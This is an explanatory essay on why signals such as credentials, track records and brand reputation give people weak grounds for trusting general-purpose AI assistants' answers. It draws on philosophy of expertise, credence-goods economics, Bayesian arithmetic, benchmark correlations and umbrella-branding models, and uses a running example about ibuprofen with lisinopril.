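# Why reputation-based trust signals break down for general-purpose assistants

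## How people judge answers they cannot check

Most of what people believe about medicine, law or how their car works comes from others, and they can seldom check it. They rely instead on signs such as a familiar name, a diploma or a neighbour's recommendation. Philosophers and economists have long studied how these signs work for doctors, mechanics and expert witnesses. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people have also been taking their questions to general-purpose assistants, each of which is one AI system, with one name, that answers questions in almost any subject. It is far from obvious that the same signs work for these assistants.

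Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, hurts her back and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen for a week. Her doctor tells her to avoid it because the two drugs together can strain the kidneys. A health website gives a milder warning, with a reviewer's name at the foot of the page. An assistant tells her, in three tidy paragraphs, that a few days should be fine if her kidneys are healthy. She knows no pharmacology, so she needs some other reason to believe any of them.

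She knows something about each source. The doctor holds a licence and has treated her for years. She has heard of the organisation behind the website. The assistant comes from a famous company, writes well, and was right last month about a tax form. Each of these facts may be a trust signal, which is an observable fact about a source or an answer that changes how likely the answer is to be right. She needs these facts to give her warrant, which is a good reason to believe an answer, whether or not she can check it.

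A single fact about a source can give people a reason to believe it or take that reason away. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a paper on how laypeople should choose between specialists, describes a listener sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while a man nearby calls out the make and colour of passing vehicles. It is reasonable for the listener to believe him. If the listener then looks up and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold, that is no longer reasonable, even though his descriptions have not changed.

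People can also feel convinced without good reason. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users who had taken legal problems to AI systems in *Credible, Not Always Correct*. Some acted on the advice purely because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked an online community about the advice before acting on it.

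### Why many answers are credence goods

How much a person has to rely on signals depends on what she can find out for herself, and when. Economists sort goods on this basis. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying (the style of a dress), and experience qualities, which she learns only by using the product (the taste of a brand of canned tuna). In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods. The buyer of a credence good or service cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was what she needed.

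In the standard example, a garage replaces a car engine that needed only a small adjustment, and the car runs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that the customer can observe only whether the problem is still there, so a needless repair and a necessary one look the same to her. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, say that she can judge whether the service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. The buyer's knowledge seems to matter a good deal. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

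Answers fall into all of these classes. A reader can check a suggested crossword entry on the spot and find a spreadsheet formula's faults by using it. But if the woman follows the ibuprofen advice and her back recovers and she feels well, she still can't tell whether the advice was right. She may have slight kidney damage that she cannot feel, or she may have taken a risk and been lucky. A contract clause that nobody ever disputes is just as hard to judge, as is pension advice, because nobody can live through the alternative.

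The comparison with the garage holds only in part. Chiu and Karni trace fraud in these markets to two causes: the seller knows more than the buyer, and it is cheaper to have the same firm diagnose and repair the fault. An assistant that answers a medical question usually has no treatment to sell, so the motive to overcharge is mostly missing, but the buyer is no less ignorant.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much not knowing the correct answer, by itself, affects whether people follow an assistant. They gave people 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had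 instructed the assistants which answers to argue for, so that some were always right, some always wrong and some right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the consistently right assistants 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21%. When they weren't told the correct answers, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one.

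Feedback had turned the answers from a credence good into an experience good, one whose quality people can judge after using it. Without feedback, people were no more suspicious after a series of conversations with a source that was always wrong than after a series with one that was always right. The 48% figure should not be read as a rate for everyday use, because the assistants were instructed to argue for falsehoods and the researchers had chosen questions on which people do badly. The failure to learn without feedback is more likely to generalize. Reliance also tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of error, which is a problem on subjects where they never get such evidence.

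### Goldman's five sources of evidence

If the woman cannot check the answer, she can try to check the people and systems that gave it. Goldman worked out what that involves for a novice who faces two experts with incompatible opinions. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Others held that people may by default believe what they are told, which is no help here, because nobody can believe two sources that contradict each other. Goldman wanted to know whether the novice could have good reasons for preferring one expert while remaining a novice. He listed five places to look:

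- the arguments that the experts give for their own view and against the rival view
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who are qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices have difficulty judging experts by their arguments. Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth the novice cannot assess, and exoteric ones, whose truth she can. For the woman with the sore back, the doctor's account of blood flow through the kidney is esoteric, while his remark that the leaflet in her packet of lisinopril mentions ibuprofen is exoteric, because she can read the leaflet. Most of the premises that matter are esoteric. But she may still notice that one expert has a rebuttal for every point while the other never answers any, and Goldman thinks she may reasonably take this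 as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of greater expertise. He considers quick and smooth replies weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

Polished writing is an even weaker sign of accuracy when the source is an assistant. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, observes that people who can talk like physicists have usually learned some physics, so their style is some guide to substance. Training a language model on expert prose breaks this link, because the model can sound like an expert whether or not the content is right. Magnus also relies on a 2023 episode in which ChatGPT could not consult the legal databases it claimed to have checked. That part of his case is dated, since assistants now routinely search outside sources, but his point about style does not depend on it.

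An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice can therefore learn something useful from knowing who paid for a study, even without knowing any oncology. Goldman argues that agreement among experts adds weight only to the extent that they reached their views somewhat independently. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, in the rare cases where a novice can get them.

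People already seem to do much of this. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compared Goldman's list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages and found close parallels: people weigh a source's past performance, access to the facts and incentives, as well as the majority view. They also note that nobody has directly studied how novices choose experts, and that novices differ a lot in how well they judge messages and their sources.

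### Levy's objection

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that a novice cannot apply any of Goldman's five sources well without the expertise she lacks. To discount agreement that comes from herding, she must know how much deference is normal in that field, which varies even between branches of one discipline. Funding can corrupt research, but climate scientists also depend on grants, and it takes inside knowledge to see why an oil company's money distorts research more than a public agency's does. Long-running disputes often have people with strong credentials on both sides. For example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the campaign against climate science.

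New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, a driver would have to compare mechanics across many customers, allowing for how and where each customer drives.

Levy argues that people use the five sources to extend trust they already have. They trust the experts certified by institutions they already trust, whether those are universities or a rival set of institutions. Both groups are equally careful, but only people who started from good sources get good results. Levy therefore expects little from giving novices better advice. He recommends changing their environment so that signals of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. This would mean giving more accurate news sources wider reach, making genuine experts more prominent than charlatans, and having widely trusted institutions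 endorse well-tested claims. He argues that commerce went through a similar change when towns grew too large for buyers to know their sellers, and trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. He admits that an equivalent for knowledge would be hard to build without giving governments or companies too much power.

Levy's argument is strongest for disputes like climate, where somebody has an interest in faking every sign a layperson might use. Nobody is campaigning to mislead people about ibuprofen and lisinopril, and Levy grants that the criteria filter out some bad testimony. But the idea of extended trust fits the ordinary case too. The woman trusts her doctor because she trusts the body that licenses doctors. It is much less clear what trust she would be extending to the assistant, unless it is the trust she has learned to place in people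 who write the way it does.

### How much a signal is worth

Both philosophers leave open how far a given signal should move anybody. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, settles this once two frequencies are known. In terms of odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if the answer is right ÷ chance of the signal if it is wrong)

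Suppose a source answers 1,000 questions of some kind and gets 700 right. Suppose also that some mark, such as a reference to a named clinical guideline, appears on 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, making it three times as likely to accompany a right answer. The mark then appears on 420 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so an answer that has it is right 87.5% of the time, compared with 70% for all answers. An answer without the mark is less likely to be right than the average answer, since only 280 of those 520 are right, or about 54%.

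If the mark also appears on 60% of the wrong answers, it sits on 420 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so a marked answer has a 70% chance of being right, the same as without the mark. However impressive it looks, a mark that is equally common on right and wrong answers doesn't help a reader tell them apart. A reader who mistakes it for the stronger kind will be 87.5% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. Fluent prose from an assistant is plausibly close to this case, appearing about as often in wrong answers as in right ones.

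The same arithmetic shows the difference between knowing about a source and knowing about an answer. A company's name may be the reason to start at 70% rather than 50%. But the name appears on every answer the assistant gives, including the wrong ones, so it cannot help anyone tell one answer from another.

### Four conditions for a reputation

A reputation carries past results forward to the next case, and it can do so only under certain conditions. The checklist here is this reference's own and comes from no single author:

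- The source stays the same.
- People see its past results.
- Results in one domain predict results in another, a domain being a subject or type of task in which one can measure a source's accuracy separately.
- The signal is hard to fake.

A plumber who has worked in the same small town for twenty years meets all four. He is the same man with the same habits as last winter, so what the neighbours say about the job he did then still applies to him. They can see how the job turned out, because a leak either stops or comes back. But they can't tell whether they needed the new valve he sold them, so that part of his work remains a credence good, and his reputation is weaker evidence about it. His jobs also resemble one another. Someone who solders a sound joint under a sink will probably manage one behind a boiler, so praise for the sink is some evidence about the boiler.

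A bad plumber can have a van painted within days, and good and bad plumbers both drive painted vans, so a painted van is weak evidence of skill. He would find it much harder to get thirty households to vouch for repairs that failed, because they all live on the same few streets and had to clean up the water themselves.

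## What success in one subject says about another

A woman with a sore back asks an assistant about ibuprofen. Her only evidence of its reliability is that it was right about her tax form last month. To trust it about ibuprofen for that reason, she has to assume that a source that is good at one thing is probably good at another. Every general reputation depends on this inference. People make it when they hire a plumber to fix the boiler because he did well with the sink. The inference can be strong or nearly worthless, and a short formula shows what determines its strength.

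Suppose somebody measures the accuracy of many sources in two domains, A and B. The correlation between the two sets of results, written r, is 1 if a source's standing in A fixes its standing in B exactly, and 0 if it is no guide at all. Suppose too that the sources have the same average accuracy, m, in both domains and vary around it by the same amount. For someone who knows a source's accuracy in A, the best simple estimate of its accuracy in B is then

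E[B|A] = m + r(A − m)

An assistant's expected accuracy in a second subject is the average accuracy plus a fraction r of its lead over the average in the first subject. Suppose the average is 80% for both tax and drug questions, and an assistant gets 95% of tax questions right, a lead of 15 points. If r is 0.8, 12 of those points carry over, and its expected accuracy on drug questions is 92%. If r is 0.2, only 3 points carry over, and its expected accuracy is 83%. Without the tax results, the estimate would be 80%.

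A low r also makes the estimate for B less certain. If the sources' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate for B has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − r²), which is 6 points when r is 0.8 and 9.8 when r is 0.2. In the second case, the tax results hardly narrow the range.

The woman is worse off than the formula suggests, because she has seen only one tax answer, and establishing a figure like 95% takes many more checks. She also needs a value of r for AI models, and she could learn nothing about them from a value measured on accountants and pharmacists.

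### How far competence carries over in people

Among people, r, the correlation between success in one subject and success in another, is usually above zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and later researchers have almost always found the same pattern. But someone choosing whom to believe wants to know how likely a person is to be right, and mental tests don't quite measure that.

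*The General Factor Of Correctness*, a Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, asks whether people who were right about one controversial question are right about others more often than chance. His example is an economist who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when most experts thought the idea bizarre. The evidence later favoured it. The question is whether this is a reason to take his economics more seriously.

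Alexander argues that finding a correlation between success in one subject and success in another could be of little use, for several reasons. Anyone who always sides with the experts will be right about most things, so only a person's departures from expert opinion should count. Intelligence or education might explain the whole effect. The effect might also come entirely from people at the bottom of the scale. Believers in Bigfoot, for example, may be wrong about a lot else, which would produce a correlation without helping anyone choose between two sensible people. Some people may also be better at assigning probabilities.

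The best evidence Alexander finds is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which a few thousand ordinary people estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The same small group kept beating the rest. One of them was a pharmacist who said she knew little about international affairs, and the group reportedly outperformed CIA analysts with classified information by as much as 30%. But all the questions were about international affairs, so the tournament couldn't show whether the same people would do well on sports or the climate. Alexander also looked at a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong and found that skill with probabilities correlated with certain opinions on other subjects, but only at around 0.1. If correlations between domains were that small, a 15-point lead in one would predict a lead of only a point or two in the next.

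In some famous cases, competence in one subject did not carry over to another. Newton spent years on alchemy and Biblical prophecy, and the chemist Linus Pauling came to believe that huge doses of vitamin C could fix people's health. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in fields where they lack competence. Alexander points out that such stories may mislead, since people remember a brilliant man's silly belief and forget the many unremarkable people who shared it.

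Whether success in one subject carries over to another seldom matters much in practice with human experts, because people can see where an expert's field ends. Hardly anyone asks an accountant about ibuprofen, and an accountant who is asked will probably suggest a pharmacist. People who heard Linus Pauling on vitamins could at least notice that he was a chemist talking about medicine. A general-purpose assistant has no single field. It answers a tax question and a kidney question in the same window and the same prose, and nothing on the screen shows when the user has moved beyond the subjects it is good at.

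### How uneven current models are

She needs such a mark because the models behind these assistants show uneven competence, meaning that one system's accuracy differs greatly between domains, or between questions that look alike to a person. AI researchers often call this the "jagged frontier".

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 prompts, some with images, that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model is shown a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if it was simple to explain, if failing it would look absurd for such a capable system, and if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. From these questions they built families of four closely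 related prompts to see whether a model that solved one also solved the others.

Researchers tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%. Some of the other models, which included smaller and faster ones, did far worse. Across all 18, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. For a model with a gap near 80 points, one right answer is poor evidence that it will correctly answer even a slightly reworded version of the same question.

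These figures overstate how often a typical user will get a wrong answer, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text. Someone who types a question about back pain is therefore less likely to get a wrong answer than someone who uploads a photograph of a pill and asks what it is.

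Models' abilities are uneven even within vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, the models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as their overall accuracy rose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trailed the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception despite performing better overall. Models with similar overall scores can have quite different strengths, so the overall score is a poor guide to what a given model will get wrong.

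Some apparent weaknesses in a model come from flaws in the test, though. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert re-grading of six physics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score models. All six had flaws, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes, that made the models look substantially worse than they were. On the corrected questions in every benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right answer at least once in four attempts more than 90% of the time. Anyone relying on the published scores would have wrongly counted physics as a weakness. If specialists with answer keys can misjudge a model's ability, a user relying on a handful of conversations has little hope of working out which subjects an assistant is good at.

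### What people infer

People nevertheless form views about where an assistant will do well, and several experiments show how. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Participants who got no feedback thought the other person had beaten them by 0.8 points on average, and the AI by 3.0. They also expected the AI's results to vary less from topic to topic than a person's, so in the terms of the formula they gave it a higher average and a flatter profile.

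The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to the humans' on each topic. Participants who saw the real scores adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets, but after all sixteen they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well. Most participants would have had little experience with chatbots at the time, so the numbers may have changed since.

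A single answer seems to have much less influence. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these generalisations, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers had to search for pairs that led to revisions. A wrong answer in chemistry tended to lower expectations about metabolism, whereas a right answer about a television sitcom had no effect on expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers led to revisions more often than right ones, with estimated probabilities of 46% and 32% in a statistical model the researchers fitted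 to the responses.

This r seems sensible because it is high for neighbouring subjects and near zero for distant ones. It may seem to conflict with the trivia players' expectation that AI would be good at everything, but they estimated how good AI was, while the people in the later study reported how much one piece of evidence changed their view. A person who already expects an assistant to be good at most subjects has little reason to revise that view when the assistant gets an answer right in one of them. The woman may have trusted the assistant about ibuprofen before she asked about tax.

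Reasonable inferences about a model can be wrong if its abilities are arranged differently from a person's. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user realizes that the first model is good only for arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. She sees the second model do multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all of mathematics, and gives it 100 questions in each of the three subjects. It answers 200 of the 300 correctly. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question, but a third of its answers are wrong because she also trusts it with a subject it can't do.

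The study tested for this effect in eight models of the time by combining their real answers with the researchers' own statistical model of people's beliefs. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but lowest when a user needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer. In that demanding case the differences were small, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, in the lead at 0.392. The result is also dated now, but the calculus example doesn't depend on it, because it applies to any model that fails where people don't expect it to.

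People expect an assistant to be weak where humans are weak. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, took 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests and measured how many people got each one wrong. They then gave the questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but its errors were spread evenly over questions that people found easy and hard. Participants who had to predict its results still expected it to do worse on questions that were harder for humans, though their predictions fell only about half as steeply as when they were predicting a person's results. They also lost more confidence after seeing it fail an easy question than a hard one. Current models are far better at school maths, so the 82% is out of date, but the findings about people's expectations will probably hold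 for longer.

In another of their experiments, participants repeatedly chose between a human and the AI for two types of task. Humans did better on the easy type (78% against 66%) and the AI did much better on the hard type (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to split the work. After 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants still gave both types to the AI when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. Only 15% did when the researchers presented it as an anonymous black box. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this by proposing that people think of each agent as having a single level of ability. People who think this way will expect an agent that does better at hard tasks to do better at easy ones too, and so treat r as close to 1.

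The same habit can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux worked with a parenting website's chatbot, and parents had rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful. The researchers collected pairs of answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but in which one mistake was more human than the other. For instance, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install the seat, which is the more human mistake, or it might discuss baby food. About 900 current or expecting parents each saw one kind of mistake. Trust fell 75% further among those who saw the less human mistakes, and 39% of them then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others.

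A later experiment casts some doubt on how general this is. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for a correct diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers had also predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that failures on easy diagrams would lower bids more than failures on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 after hard ones, a difference too small to rule out chance.

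People may punish absurd mistakes less when the pattern of failure is easy to see. Participants watched the diagrams go from simple to complex or the reverse, so they could learn where the tool failed. They then bid on more diagrams of the same kind and didn't have to guess about another subject. When a separate questionnaire asked how useful they expected AI to be in general, those who had seen failures on simple diagrams did lose significantly more confidence. That fits the idea that strange errors matter most when people generalise widely, though it is one result among several and the effect was small.

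Using an assistant a lot may not, by itself, teach people how it differs from them. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose for themselves than to what the model chose, and participants with more experience of AI did no better. These were questions of preference with no correct answers, so the results are not direct evidence about accuracy.

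### The common factor across benchmarks

AI models' results in different subjects are strongly correlated, which is a good reason to give an assistant's success in one subject some weight in another. The research organisation Epoch AI compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so models tend to come in much the same order whichever test is used. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses this regularity to put scores from many tests on a single scale of capability.

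The pattern resembles the one Spearman found in people. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one common factor captures about half of the variation in scores, compared with the 40% to 60% psychologists typically find in batteries of human tests. If 0.68 is a fair estimate of r, a model with a 15-point lead in one category should lead by about 10 points in another. On this evidence, the woman's inference from tax to ibuprofen looks reasonable, and better than most inferences people make about each other outside their fields.

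Some of that correlation comes from mixing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the figures. Similarly, height and reading ability correlate strongly across a primary school, where ages vary, but much less within a single class. People mostly choose among current assistants, for which the correlation is probably lower but still positive.

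But even a perfect rank correlation would show only which model is better, which is a different question from hers. If she has to pick one of two assistants and knows only that the first does better on law exams, she should pick the first for medical questions too. The benchmark evidence supports using a general reputation this way.

She has already picked a model, though, and wants to know whether to believe what it told her. For that she needs to know how accurate it is in the new domain, which rankings don't show. The formula gave 92% only because it assumed the same average in both domains. If models instead average 80% on tax questions and 20% at counting objects in pictures, with the same spread as before, a model with 95% on tax and an r of 0.8 has an expected accuracy of 20 + 0.8 × 15, or 32%, at counting. It would be one of the best models at counting but still get about two-thirds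 of its answers wrong. Accuracy this low is realistic, since every model in *HumanSightBench* got less than 28% of the counting questions right.

Even if she knew how accurate the assistant was on drug questions, she wouldn't know how far to trust its answer to hers. Suppose it gets 92% of drug questions right. Out of 1,000, 800 might be routine questions that it always answers correctly, and the other 200 might depend on some combination of drugs, doses and illnesses that it gets right 60% of the time. That makes 920 right answers. If her question about lisinopril and ibuprofen is one of the 800, she can rely on the answer, but if it is one of the 200, she is taking a serious risk with her kidneys. She couldn't tell from the 92% figure which group her question belongs to, though a pharmacist might know at a glance.

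## Brand and company reputation

The woman asking about ibuprofen has never seen an accuracy figure for drug questions, but she knows which company makes her assistant. The company is famous and rich, and it presumably doesn't want to harm its customers. People rely on brand names in the same way when they buy toothpaste or paint. Economists have worked out that this is reasonable as long as the company, honest or not, earns more by keeping its good name than it would by cheating.

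### How a good name can guarantee quality

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler set out the argument in 1981 for experience goods, whose quality buyers can't judge before paying. If the price only just covers the cost of making the product well, the firm will cheat by making it cheaply, because it loses nothing when its customers leave. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above that cost, and the firm loses that premium permanently once they catch it cheating.

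Let k be what the firm saves on one unit by making it badly, m the premium on one unit, and i the interest rate per period. Receiving m in every future period is worth m/i now. In this notation, the condition that Rasmusen, in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, derives from Klein and Leffler's argument is

k ≤ m/i

A firm stays honest if cheating once would gain it no more than the present value of the premiums it would lose. Suppose a can of outdoor paint costs $10 to make badly and $14 to make well, each customer buys one can a year, and the interest rate is 10%. Cheating saves $4 a can. If the paint sells for $15, the premium over the cost of making it well is $1 a year, which is worth $10 now, so the firm makes good paint. If it sells for $14.20, the future premiums are worth only $2, so the firm cheats. The lowest price that keeps the firm honest is $14.40, and a buyer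 who knew the costs would be right to distrust any cheaper paint.

This assumes that buyers always find out about bad paint within the year. If they find out only with probability d, the firm risks its future premiums only that often, and the condition becomes

k ≤ d × m/i

When buyers catch half of all cheating, the premium has to double, from 40 cents to 80. It has to be $4 when they catch a tenth and $40 when they catch a hundredth, so paint that costs $14 to make would have to sell for $54, which few people would pay. If buyers never find out, as with a pure credence good, no premium is high enough.

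Good products also fail sometimes. *Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* (Cabral, 2007) adds this to the model by letting buyers see whether a product worked but not how hard the firm tried. Buyers who never forgive a failure will then eventually abandon an honest firm because of bad luck. If one in twenty batches of well-made paint peels anyway, the paint maker's reputation is worth a third less than if such paint never peeled. The firm then has less to lose, so it is more tempted to cheat.

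### One name on several products

A firm with an umbrella brand uses one name for several different products, as Virgin has done with records, an airline and vodka. A general-purpose assistant is an extreme case, since one name covers thousands of subjects. A firm with more products under its name has more to lose by cheating on any of them, but it can also gain more by cheating on all of them at once. Cabral shows that these two effects cancel out if buyers always see quality after buying, because a second product doubles both what the firm can lose and what it can gain.

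Selling two products under one name starts to help when buyers miss some of the cheating. *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2004) models a firm that chooses the quality of two products once and sells each of them for two periods. Suppose a product costs 40 cents over both periods to make well and nothing to make badly, and buyers pay $1 for it in each period if they trust it. After the first period, buyers notice a bad product 30% of the time. A firm selling one product earns $1.60 by making it well. Making it badly earns $1 plus a 70% chance of another $1, or $1.70 on average, so the firm cheats.

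Now suppose both products carry the same name, and buyers who find a fault in either abandon both. Honesty now earns the most, at $3.20. A firm that cheats on both products will escape notice only 49% of the time, so it can expect $2.98, and cheating on just one would bring in $3.00. With these costs, sharing a name makes the firm honest only when the chance of detection is between about 23% and 40%. Above that range the firm would be honest anyway, and below it the firm cheats on both.

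If good products sometimes fail, harsh buyers cost an honest firm a lot of money, because one unlucky failure makes them stop buying both of its products. Cabral finds that a firm that cares enough about its future income does best by selling both products under one name to more forgiving buyers, who leave only when both fail at once.

These models explain why a firm might keep quality up. Others treat quality as fixed and explain what buyers can learn from the name. In Birger Wernerfelt's 1988 model, an established product serves as a bond, or deposit, that the firm forfeits if its new product is bad. The firm knows the quality of both products, and the two are unrelated, so the old product's quality is no evidence by itself of the new one's. But as Hakenes and Peitz explain, buyers have some chance of discovering each product's quality after it goes on sale, and a shared name leads them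 to pool what they discover. A firm with a bad new product would risk the sales of its good one, so only a firm with two good products uses the same name for both, and buyers can infer from that choice that the new product is good.

*Stretching firm and brand reputation* (Cabral, 2000) assumes instead that everything a firm sells shares a single level of quality. Cabral's example is Canon, which made its name in cameras and began selling photocopiers in the mid-1970s. Making a good photocopier takes much the same skills as making a good camera, so people who liked the cameras had reason to expect a good photocopier. A bad photocopier would also have lowered their opinion of the cameras. Better firms have less to fear from this effect and are more willing to extend their names, so here too the decision to extend a name is evidence of the firm's quality.

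Shoppers seem to link products this way. Rasmusen cites a 2001 study of supermarket scanner data, which found that existing customers bought less of a grocery company's original product after the company put the same brand name on a new product that failed.

Rasmusen shows that a firm can extend its reputation to a second product only if it has profit to spare on the first. Suppose the paint maker also sells brushes, which cost $2 more to make well than badly, and buyers won't pay any premium for them. If competition holds the premium on paint to 40 cents, the firm's future premiums are worth $4, just enough to keep the paint good. Cheating on both products would save it $6, so it cheats. A firm with no rivals in paint might charge $17, which makes its future premiums worth $30. It would not risk $30 to save $6, so buyers can trust its brushes too. This works only if buyers hold what Rasmusen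 calls "umbrella beliefs", meaning that if they catch the firm cheating on one product, they expect it to cheat on all of them.

### Do the assumptions hold for an assistant?

These models all work only if buyers discover at least some failures. Users of an assistant discover failures in some subjects but hardly ever in others, and in those others they are unlikely to grow suspicious, as Jones and colleagues found. In the paint formula, d would be fairly high for spreadsheets and close to zero for much medical and legal advice, so a company that cared only about its reputation would fix spreadsheet failures before failures in that advice.

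Users who catch an error may stay anyway. A shopper can give up a firm's paint and go on buying its brushes, but an assistant comes as one subscription or one free account. Leaving over a bad drug answer would mean losing its help with tax and spreadsheets too. A user could instead stop asking it about drugs, and the company would lose very little. Every assistant also makes mistakes, so users who left after a single failure would soon have no assistant left to use. They have to tolerate some errors, which puts less pressure on the company.

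Rasmusen describes a 2006 model by Hongbin Cai and Ichiro Obara in which customers judge a firm by the average quality of everything it sells. In the model, a larger firm is more tempted to let quality slip in a few of its markets, because they make up a small part of its sales. If questions about drug combinations were 1% of what people ask an assistant, and its accuracy on them fell from 95% to 65%, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.3 percentage points, which no user would notice.

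Wernerfelt's bond depends on the firm choosing which products carry its name. Canon could have sold its photocopiers under another name, so its decision to use its own gave buyers evidence about their quality. An assistant answers almost any question under the same name, including questions on subjects its makers have never tested. Companies train their models to refuse some requests and to suggest seeing a doctor, but nobody at these companies decided that the models' advice on lisinopril was good enough to carry the brand.

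Cabral's single level of quality fits better, but only for comparing models. Epoch AI found that models tend to keep their rank from one subject to the next, though each model's accuracy still varies widely across subjects. Canon's engineers could reuse what they knew about lenses and small moving parts, but it is hard to predict which skills a language model will reuse.

It's unclear whether AI companies have the spare profit that Rasmusen's argument requires. Several of them offer similar assistants, and many users pay nothing, which suggests that companies earn little spare profit from any one user. A company may still protect its reputation because it expects large profits later.

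### When the company doesn't know where its model fails

Even a company with a lot to lose can only prevent the errors it knows how to prevent. The paint maker can make good paint by spending another $4. Hakenes and Peitz note that a firm can use its brand as a guarantee only if it can judge a product's quality before launch. An AI company can spend more on training and testing, which will probably raise its model's average accuracy, but it can't check every future answer in advance and remove the wrong ones. It also can't count on tests to find all the errors, because Kelly and colleagues found that even the best models are inconsistent.

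Suppose an assistant gets 92% of drug questions right. Of the eight wrong answers in every hundred, perhaps three come from weaknesses the company knows about and could pay to fix. A strong enough incentive would bring accuracy up to 95%. The other five would remain however much the company stood to lose, and they would look just like the right answers.

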